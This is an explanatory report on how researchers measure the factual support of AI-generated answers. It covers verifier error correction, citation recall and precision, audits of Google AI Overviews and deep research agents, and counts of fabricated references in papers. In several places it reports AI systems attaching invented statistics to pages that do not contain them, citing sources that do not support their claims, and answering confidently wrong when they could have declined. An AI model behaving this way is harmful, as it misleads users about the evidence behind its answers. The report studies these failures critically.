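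Researchers could also plant errors by changing a date or a name in true claims about obscure subjects, then count how many the verifier marks as contradicted. If it caught only 5% of them, a contradicted share of 1% among the AI system's claims would suggest that about 20% of those claims were false. Researchers could also check whether the subjects exist, since *LLMPEDIA* warns that some may be invented. They could start with the 122 subjects that have neither a Wikipedia article nor usable web evidence.

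### How prompts and subjects change the result

Saeed and Razniewski tried eight ways of prompting GPT-5-mini and checked 500 articles from each against Wikipedia. The share of claims left unresolved ranged from 2.9% to 7.7%. With the simplest prompt, asking the model to write a fact sheet before each article cut this share from 6.0% to 3.4%. Allowing the model slightly more reasoning raised the share of contradicted claims in every comparison, from 4.5% to 8.2% with the simplest prompt. The researchers attribute this increase to extra speculative detail.

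The choice of subjects made a much larger difference. In this table, the model, the prompt and the type of record are the same throughout:

| Subjects of the articles | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from a short run of 5,000 articles | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia subjects | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Random sample of the million articles | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
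| Six links from the starting subject | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

A company could therefore report a far lower unresolved share by testing its model on famous subjects, without improving the model. The 4.5% in the first row is harder to explain. Errors may be easier to catch on well-covered subjects, but the most-edited subjects are also very well covered, and Wikipedia contradicted only 0.8% of the claims about them.

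Models differ in how often Wikipedia supports their claims, even when the subjects are the same. On a sample of subjects that all three models had written about, the share of supported claims was 88.6% for GPT-5-mini and 79.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3.

### When verifiers disagree

To test GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts, a person reviewed 99 of them using the same evidence the model had. The reviewer agreed with 29 of the 33 supported verdicts, 31 of the 33 unresolved ones and 27 of the 33 contradicted ones. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the reviewer judged 37 claims supported, close to the model's 33.

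That holds only for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the random sample, supported verdicts are more than twice as common as unresolved ones, so mistakes among them matter more. If the reviewer agreed with the model at the same rates there, the supported share would fall from 68.4% to between 60% and 62%. This estimate is rough because it rests on few verdicts, and the published totals contain an error. They list 24 claims that the reviewer judged contradicted, fewer than the 27 that the reviewer and the model both judged contradicted.

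Disagreement was much greater in an audit of Reddit Answers, the AI search feature that summarizes Reddit users' comments. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) split some of its answers into claims and checked 2,000 of them. The records were the comments each answer quoted, those it listed without quoting, and eight similar comments from the same discussions. The two verifiers were MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against documents, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

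MiniCheck found 28.8% of the claims unsupported by any of these comments, and GPT-4o-mini found 11.0%. Both rejected 8.7%, and at least one rejected 31.1%. The researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.42 for the quoted comments and only 0.09 for the comments the answers had neither quoted nor listed.

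Goyal and colleagues conclude that these measurements cannot establish the true rate. The 8.7% is a reasonable estimate of the clearest failures, but the true rate could be lower, because both verifiers can mark the same supported claim as unsupported. It could also be higher than 31.1%, because both can miss the same unsupported claim. Comparisons between subjects look more reliable, because claims about finance had the highest unsupported rate with both verifiers.

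### Correcting for verifier error

If researchers know how often a verifier errs, they can correct its overall rate. The standard method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses two figures. Here, sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it correctly passes. If p is the true unsupported rate, the flagged claims are the unsupported ones that the verifier catches plus the supported ones that it wrongly flags:

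observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a verifier flags 11% of claims as unsupported, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated share of claims that are actually unsupported is then p = (0.11 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.75 = 0.08, or 8%. Among 2,000 claims, 160 would be unsupported. The verifier would catch 128 of them and wrongly flag 92 of the 1,840 supported claims, for a total of 220 flagged claims, or 11%.

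The two error rates here are invented, and the corrected rate depends heavily on them. With a specificity of 0.89, it would be zero, because false alarms alone could account for every flag. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99, it would be 17%.

The correction requires separate values for sensitivity and specificity. MiniCheck's published balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 77.4% on a standard test. If its sensitivity on the Reddit claims were 0.80 and its specificity 0.748, its observed rate of 28.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 7%. If they were 0.70 and 0.848, which have the same average, the true rate would be about 25%.

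*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. For the verifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the rate is too high when fewer than 20% of claims are unsupported and too low when more are. A survey that compared a good chatbot with a bad one would therefore understate the difference between them.

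To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample of claims that the verifier has also judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labeled cases narrow the 95% confidence interval to 10 percentage points. Correcting for a poor verifier takes more labeled cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to just over 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

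*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that decided whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On human-labeled pairs, the judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs. The labeled sample included no pairs of comments by two human reviewers, so they had to assume that the judge's error rates also applied to those pairs.

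LLMpedia would need a similar assumption, but it would be poorly supported. A verifier that catches wrong dates in long articles about famous people may miss most errors about obscure people, so researchers should label a separate sample for each level of obscurity. They also need more than two error rates because there are three verdicts, and a supported claim can be wrongly marked as either contradicted or unresolved.

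### Limits of the records

Even a perfect verifier can't resolve a claim that the records don't cover. Wikipedia covers Western subjects better than those from the Global South. Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia was the hardest to check of the three historical topics that Saeed and Razniewski tested. On that topic, 35.1% of Llama 3.3's claims were unresolved, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5-mini's. An answer about local history in Java would probably be harder to check than one about London.

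Other records exist but can't be accessed. LLMpedia's web search left out pages behind paywalls or CAPTCHAs. Pavlíček and colleagues used archived web pages, and only 39 of 99 real-world claims still had every page the original annotators cited.

Records that copy one another do not provide independent support. To avoid counting Wikipedia twice, LLMpedia's web search blocks Wikipedia and its mirrors, but a newspaper may still have taken a date from Wikipedia. The search also admits some sites that nobody rated. Unlisted .org addresses, which anyone can register, receive a default quality score of 70, above the required 60.

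A chatbot is not independent of a record that it learned from. If Wikipedia gives the wrong year for a station's closure, a model may repeat the error, and a verifier checking against Wikipedia will then mark the claim as supported. Wikipedia's sourcing is also incomplete. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) checked claims in the main text of articles about notable people and found that the publicly accessible sources cited there did not support about 27% of the claims.

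AI-written records make such circular support more likely. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, scores 0.49 for similarity to Wikipedia's wording on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 for LLMpedia. Grokipedia and Wikipedia may therefore amount to a single source when they agree. LLMpedia is a public website with about a million pages, most of them unaudited. A verifier that searches the open web could find one of GPT-5-mini's articles there and use it to confirm a claim by GPT-5-mini. The site warns visitors that its articles are AI-generated, but a program that extracts passages could easily leave out the warning.

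Old records can also contradict claims that have since become true. Suppose the railway station reopened in 2025. A fact-checker that searches a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, as Dixit and Pandey's can, may find an article describing the station as closed and mark the claim that it reopened as contradicted. If the article doesn't give the station's status, the claim stays unresolved until someone updates the article. This delay can create a false trend. If researchers checked chatbot answers from 2024 and 2026 against today's records, the newer answers could look less checkable only because people had had less time to update the records.

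## Testing whether cited sources support the claims

Many AI systems now cite web pages for their claims, so a verifier already has a record and only needs to decide whether it supports the claim. Often it doesn't, even when the page is reputable and on topic.

### Citation recall and precision

The usual standard is Rashkin and colleagues' "According to P, s" test, and they called a statement that passes it "attributable to identified sources". In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang applied the idea to search engines that write answers, and introduced citation recall and citation precision as measures. As Sielinski (2026) recounts in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, they found that these engines often cited sources that did not support the claims. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, automated the judgment with a model that tests whether the cited passage entails the claim. AttributionBench,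 a later benchmark, focuses on that judging step. Most of the 2026 audits below use a general-purpose language model as the verifier and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

Suppose a chatbot writes this paragraph about the railway station, citing five pages labeled A to E:

> The station opened in 1871 (A). It has two platforms and a listed footbridge (B, C). Its first stationmaster had been a ship's carpenter. The building is now a café (D, E).

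| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A gives the year 1871 | Fully supported |
| Platforms and footbridge | B lists the footbridge but not the platforms, and C mentions neither | Partly supported |
| Stationmaster | No citation | Unsupported |
| Café | D and E both describe the café | Fully supported |

All four sentences need support and two have full support, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations (A, D and E) fully support their sentence, so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. A verifier who also accepted partial support would report 75% recall and 80% precision.

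Precision can rise while recall stays the same or falls. Deleting the useless citation C would raise precision to 75% and leave recall at 50%. A chatbot that cited only page A would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%.

Some audits leave out uncited sentences, which would raise the example paragraph's score from 50% to 67% (2/3). Others compare each claim with every page the answer cites, not just the pages attached to that claim. If page A mentioned the ship's carpenter, this pooled check would count the third sentence as supported and raise the score from 50% to 75%, even though a reader would still have to search all five pages to find the evidence.

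### Support, use and truth

A page can support a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from it. The model may have learned the café's location in training, written the sentence from memory and then found a page to match. Citation recall would be the same as if the model had taken the location from the page.

To tell whether a claim came from a source or from the model's training, researchers need to control what the model reads. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave models a short brief about a neighborhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, with figures computed from open map data. Perez labeled each claim by origin (the brief or the model's training) and by correctness. Each case also included a false premise that the brief refuted, and across 16 model configurations, resistance to that premise varied more by model family and generation than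 by size. Auditors of a commercial search engine usually can't run this kind of test, because they can't choose the pages that the model reads.

Whether a source supports a claim is also a different question from whether the claim is true. Zhang and colleagues give two medical examples, a claim that matches an outdated guideline and a correct claim whose quotation doesn't adequately support it.

### Google's AI Overviews

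AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026. An Overview appeared for 7,583 of them (13.7%). The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

The researchers collected the pages that each Overview cited. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, an xAI model, split the Overviews into claims and compared each claim with the full text of all the collected pages for that Overview, which makes this a pooled check. It gave verdicts on 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews:

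| Verdict | What the cited pages contain | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less specific terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing on the point | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. For about 4.1% of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages conflicted with one another. For example, one Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but its cited pages described a flyby. The collected text did not address the other 7.0%, such as a claim that Coachella tickets were available on the AXS website.

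The "vague" verdict is lenient. One claim judged vague gave an expected end time for the 2026 Oscars, but the only page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. If vague claims counted as unsupported, the rate of unsupported claims would be 15.4%.

The rate also differs for whole answers. Of the Overviews, 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim. Zhang and colleagues recount that SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical answers, also judged whole responses and found half or more not fully supported.

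Three limits of the method affect the 11.0%:

- **Missed claims.** Two people read 100 of the Overviews and found only 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 that Grok had extracted. But Grok had missed 273 facts, which puts its extraction recall at 83%. The unsupported rate across all facts would be 9% if the cited pages supported every missed fact and 26% if they supported none. If missed facts were unsupported twice as often as the others, it would be about 13%.
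- **Social media.** The researchers did not collect pages from platforms such as YouTube and Reddit, which made up 14% of the citations. They calculate that the rate would fall to 5.3% if those pages supported every contradicted or omitted claim in an Overview that cited one. This is too generous, because a claim that another cited page contradicts would still be in conflict with it. Crediting only the omitted claims gives about 6.7%.
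- **Live data.** Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, because many searches asked for the weather. By the time the researchers collected the cited pages, the forecasts had changed. Searches about school closings had the same problem. With most such searches removed, support in the other 18 categories ranged from 86% to 95%.

People checked a sample of 100 of the verifier's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the verifier had been too lenient. The uncertainty about the true rate therefore comes mainly from which claims and pages the researchers could collect.

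Xu and colleagues also found that the sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary first-page results. But source quality and claim support were largely independent, so citing better sites would probably not remove most of the unsupported claims. A link to a well-known newspaper is weak evidence that the newspaper published the claim.

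### Medical Overviews

Results were much worse for medical questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google with 3,611 questions in mid-September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, with physician-written criteria for marking each answer. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

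The 3,474 usable Overviews contained 24,060 statements:

| Type of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Cited, with a clear verdict | 50.6% |
| Factual but uncited | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 17.8% |
| Undecided, because a cited page was unreadable | 10.9% |

HallOumi, a model built to check claims against documents, found support for 47.1% of the statements in the first row. One unsupported statement was an instruction, found in none of the cited pages, for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head.

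HallOumi was stricter than human coders, who disagreed with it on 19 of 100 sampled statements. In 16 of those 19, the coders judged the statement supported and HallOumi had labeled it unsupported. Correcting for these errors raises the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval: 45% to 69%).

Both figures leave out uncited statements. Counting those as unsupported gives a citation recall of about 33%, or 40% with the correction. A reader who checked every factual statement against its citations would therefore be unable to verify most of them.

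Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims. Agnoli and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to harder questions and a different verifier. Their questions averaged 44 words, and support fell from 52% for the least complex to 46% for the most complex. Xu and colleagues' pooled check and shorter claims probably matter as well. They split each Overview into about 13 claims on average, while Agnoli and colleagues split each into about seven statements, and longer statements are more likely to fail. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether Overviews got better or worse between April and September.

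Agnoli and colleagues then tested whether better-supported Overviews gave better medical answers. GPT-4.1 graded each Overview against the physicians' criteria. On average, the Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained at least one.

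The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the combined score for accuracy and completeness (0.01, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). Verifier errors would weaken any real correlation, but overviews without citations also scored about the same as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%).

The researchers suggest three reasons. The cited pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, the model may rely on its training more than on the pages, or it may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. The study can't distinguish between these. In each case, a patient who confirms that the citations support an Overview still doesn't know whether its advice is good.

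Google's AI Overviews also had no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, where an error could do the most harm, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

### Deep research reports

Deep research systems search the web and combine many pages into a long report with citations. DeepResearch Bench is a common test for them. *O-Researcher* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) describes it as a set of 100 doctoral-level tasks in areas such as science, finance and software engineering. The benchmark scores report quality and citations separately. Its citation test pairs each cited statement with its page, measures the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement, and counts the supporting citations in each report. The share is a form of citation precision, so uncited statements do not lower it.

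In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) instead measured citation recall on 20 of the benchmark's tasks for the three systems that led its open-source rankings in May 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini first to classify whether each sentence in a report needed a citation, then to assess whether the citations it had were enough.

| System | Rank | Citation recall | Final-report errors that were hallucinations |
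|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 1 | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 2 | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 3 | 7.1% | 95% |

A hallucination here is a statement that nothing the system had read fully supports. The other errors are missing or incomplete citations for statements the system could have cited properly. Report quality did not reliably reflect these differences. TrajectoryKit's quality score was competitive with MS-Agent's, although its citation recall was a quarter as high. In TrajectoryKit's reports, the researchers often found an invented, precise statistic attached to a page that did not contain it.

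These systems divide the work among several AI agents. A searcher summarizes or extracts passages from web pages, a researcher combines them into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A fact or its citation can go wrong at each step. To find where, Hirsch and colleagues started from each faulty sentence in the final report:

1. They compared the sentence with everything its writer had received from other agents or the web.
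2. If the sentence did not follow from that material, or lacked the necessary citations, they blamed its writer.
3. Otherwise, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the supporting passage and repeated the check.

This method attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher agent. The order of the checks may partly explain this. If both agents mishandled the same fact, the search stopped at the orchestrator without checking the researcher. The method also makes errors, and its verdict matched the human one in 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

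AI-Q's most reliable component extracted passages from single web pages and made mistakes in only 3.8% of them. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator those passages instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate experiment, they told it not to use information without citations. They ran each version on 50 tasks:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
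| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Passages instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change lowered the quality of the reports much, if at all. The five-point gain in recall is uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. The original system's precision was much higher than its recall, so most of its citations were good but many statements had no adequate citation. A reader who checked a few links would overestimate how well the reports were supported.

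Even when every citation supports its claim, the choice of sources can be one-sided. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists "contradiction neglect", in which an agent relies on an early or prominent source and ignores others that disagree, as a typical failure. If a report cited only the studies in favor of a drug, every citation could still support its sentence.

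### Different pages in every run

An audit of one report may reveal little about the next, even if the user asks the same question. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research system the same cybersecurity prompt ten times on one day in April 2026. They compared each pair of reports by dividing the number of shared pages by the number of distinct pages in either report:

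overlap = pages cited in both reports / pages cited in at least one

The median overlap between the pages two reports cited was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 pages, so two reports had about two in common. Their subject matter overlapped more, with a median of 0.12 for the people, products and organizations they named. That overlap was highest for countries and hacking groups, which come from fairly short lists, and close to zero for security products and techniques.

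This result comes from one prompt on one system. The ten reports did not necessarily disagree, since different pages can support the same claim. But two colleagues who asked the same question would have almost no sources in common, so neither could rely on the other's check.

AI Overviews also change over time. Xu and colleagues compared Overviews for the same search on different days. Only 0.24% of the pairs cited the same set of pages, and the average overlap was 0.16. Some of this change is reasonable, since the searches were about current events.

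This variation also makes single-run comparisons unreliable. Sielinski, who works for IQRush, a vendor in this field, measured how often AI search engines cited particular websites. In one set of 200 queries about running gear, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%), so the difference could be due to chance. A comparison of two chatbots' citation recall also needs confidence intervals, ideally from several runs of each question.

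### Requiring exact quotations

When a citation points to a whole page or guideline, the reader has to find the relevant passage. In their medical test, Zhang and colleagues asked models to provide that passage as a short quotation after each claim. All 14 models received the same guideline sections, so differences between them did not come from the search for sources.

The check has three stages. The first finds claims with no quotation. In the second, a program looks for the quotation in the cited section, allowing small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle. This catches invented quotations without relying on another model's judgment. In the third, a language model sees only the question, the claim and its quotations, and decides how much of the claim they support. The strict rate counts claims with full support, and the lenient rate also counts those with partial support.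 The table shows some of the results as percentages of each model's claims:

| Model | Has an exact quotation | Lenient rate | Strict rate | Strict rate after a search for better passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
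| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly equal lenient rates, but GPT-5.4's strict rate is twice as high as Claude Opus 5's. The larger models could almost always find a relevant sentence, but many of their quotations covered only part of the claim. For example, one answer from Claude Opus 5 included advice to take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week.

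Most of the incomplete quotations had this kind of gap. In a smaller group, the model overstated the source, for instance by turning "should" into "must" or applying advice for people with diabetes to all patients. Only two of about 7,000 claims with exact quotations outright contradicted the source.

Longer sentences failed more often here too. Claude Opus 5 wrote more sentences of over 35 words than GPT-5.4, but it also had lower strict rates among sentences of similar length, so sentence length explains only part of the difference.

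The last column also counts partly supported claims if a search of the same guideline sections found full support for them. For the larger models, most of the missing evidence was already in the material they had read, so the problem looks fixable. When the researchers explicitly told the models to support every point of a claim, strict rates rose for most of them, but a gap remained.

The smaller models had more basic problems. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, which left about half its claims without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 often altered the wording of its quotations, and only 69% of them passed the program's check.

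Performance in a clinic could be worse, because the researchers generated the questions from the guidelines and the answers were therefore always in the four documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which judged whether the sources supported the claims, was also one of the 14 models tested. The researchers found no sign that it favored its own answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 70 cases.

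### News audits and their repeats

News organizations began testing AI citations earlier, with simpler methods. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in which researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran 1,600 queries on eight AI search tools. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

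The tools often gave wrong answers when they could have declined to answer. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones, and some tools invented links. A licensing deal with a publisher did not guarantee accurate citations of its articles. This test reverses the direction of citation recall by giving the tool a text and having it identify the source. A tool could fail this test and still summarize a page correctly once it had found the page.

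The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a broader study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. It found significant problems in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). These figures are percentages of whole answers, so they are not comparable with the 11.0% of claims in the AI Overviews audit. The BBC had first tested assistants on its own journalism in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. Its part of the October study found some improvement since that first test, but still many errors.

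In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions containing falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when Russia had shelled it. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Rejecting a false premise is a different task from citing a news article correctly, so this result does not show that the citation problems found in 2025 have been fixed.

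In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (August 2026), Jordaan described chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgment. Citation recall would miss many of these failures, because every sentence in a misleading summary can have a supporting source.

There is therefore little evidence that news answers have improved. It comes mainly from the BBC's two rounds, published in February and October 2025, which both predate the current models. Showing a clear trend would require asking the same questions several times at each date and scoring the answers the same way. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, on its own chatbot benchmark. Later reports could provide that comparison if they keep the method fixed.

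## References that do not exist, and whether they are becoming more common

Checking whether a source exists is easier than judging whether it supports a claim, because a program only has to search for the source, not read it and compare it with the claim. References have a standard form, with authors, a title, a year and a place of publication, and bibliographic indexes list most of the works that could be cited, so researchers can check millions of references.

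Bibliographic indexes cover well-known journals almost completely, so if nobody can find a recent article cited to one of these journals, it almost certainly does not exist. A thesis or technical report that nobody can find may just not be indexed. An audit that treats the two cases alike will count real works as fabricated.

### Matching a reference with an index

Suppose an article about rural railways cites an invented work, "Harker, J. (1998). Stationmasters and their former trades". An audit would check it in four steps:

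1. **Parse the reference.** A program finds the reference list and splits each entry into authors, title, year, journal and, if there is one, the DOI, a permanent code for a publication.
2. **Search the indexes.** The program looks up the DOI or the title in indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex.
3. **Compare the details.** It measures how similar the cited title is to the closest one in the index, and sometimes compares the authors too.
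4. **Review what remains.** People look for the unmatched references on publishers' sites and the open web.

A common measure for the third step is:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed / length of the longer title)

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) treats a reference as suspect if no indexed title is at least 0.9 similar to the cited title. If the index spelled "Station masters" as two words, its title would differ from the cited one by one edit. The longer title has 39 characters, so the similarity would be 1 − 1/39, or about 0.97, and the reference would not be suspect.

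The fourth step is slow, but software can't yet replace it. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references, of which 71 were sound and 33 had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the 33 problem references. Fabricated references are rare in ordinary papers, so an audit that only counted these flags would mostly count real works.

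### The audit of 111 million references

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by measuring a change. It covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The first title search left 4.9% of the references unmatched. Removing items that were not academic works cut this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search cleared some of the rest, but far too many remained for people to review.

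Unmatched references existed before chatbots, because of typing errors, parsing errors and gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues use the rate from before 2023 as a baseline and attribute only the increase to AI:

excess rate = current unmatched rate − unmatched rate before 2023

Suppose 900 of every 100,000 references in a collection had no match in 2022, and 1,290 had none in August 2025. The excess rate is 1.29% − 0.90% = 0.39%, or 390 fabricated references per 100,000. The method can't identify which of the 1,290 are fabricated. Any one of them has only about a 30% chance of being fabricated, so the estimate doesn't justify accusing an individual author.

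The two unmatched rates in this example are invented, but 0.39% is the actual estimate for arXiv. Zhao and colleagues' results for August 2025 were:

| Collection | Contents | Excess rate | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers, mainly in social science and law | 1.91% | 767 |
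| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for 2025. They projected the last four months from the trend up to August. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample of recent papers.

Subtracting a baseline removes only errors that stay constant. If authors began citing more material that the indexes cover poorly, the ordinary unmatched rate would rise. In the example, a rise in that rate from 0.90% to 1.10% would halve the excess to 0.19%.

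Several findings suggest that much of the increase is real. It appears in all four collections, even though they supply references in different formats. Within arXiv, the excess is higher in fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers show the same pattern. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants that produce citations automatically.

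The method also misses some fabrications. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title that Google Scholar shows several papers citing, even if the work has no entry, so a fabricated reference that enough authors copied would count as real. The researchers found that Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries for works known only from other papers' reference lists.

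Papers with nonexistent references usually contain only a few, which makes them hard for reviewers to spot. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv passed moderation, which is not designed to check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

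### Audits that confirm individual references

Topaz and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* in 2026. According to Badalova and Mayr, Topaz's team checked about 97 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. The team counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier's record did not match the citation and the title was missing from the major indexes, with some manual checking. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first two months of 2026.

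Both audits cover PubMed Central and find a steep rise, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means about 14 fabricated references per 100 papers. Topaz and colleagues' figures for 2025 imply about 0.3 per 100 papers, roughly a fortieth as many.

Part of the gap probably exists because Topaz and colleagues did not check references without identifiers, which make up 28 million of the 125.6 million they collected. A work that does not exist has no genuine identifier, so many fabricated references could be in that group. Drift in Zhao and colleagues' baseline could account for some of the rest. The true figure for biomedicine is probably between the two estimates.

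Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged possible fabrications in 2,950 papers. They then checked each of these papers by hand, stopping when they confirmed one fabricated reference, and confirmed 295:

| Year | Papers flagged by software | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14.3% | 0.28% (20 papers) |
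| 2025 | 18.1% | 2.59% (275 papers) |

The software's figures alone would have greatly overstated the problem and hidden most of its growth. Nine in ten flagged papers were false alarms, often because of errors in reading the PDF. Papers with more flags were more likely to contain a confirmed fabrication, with the share rising from 5% for those with one flag to 61% for those with four.

Computing education shows a similar increase on a much smaller scale. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) started with 113,588 references from papers published since 2021, narrowed them to 464 candidates, and confirmed 30 fabrications in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Thirteen of those 17 were in four papers, so a few careless authors could account for most of the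 rise.

### How 17.0% became 0.14%

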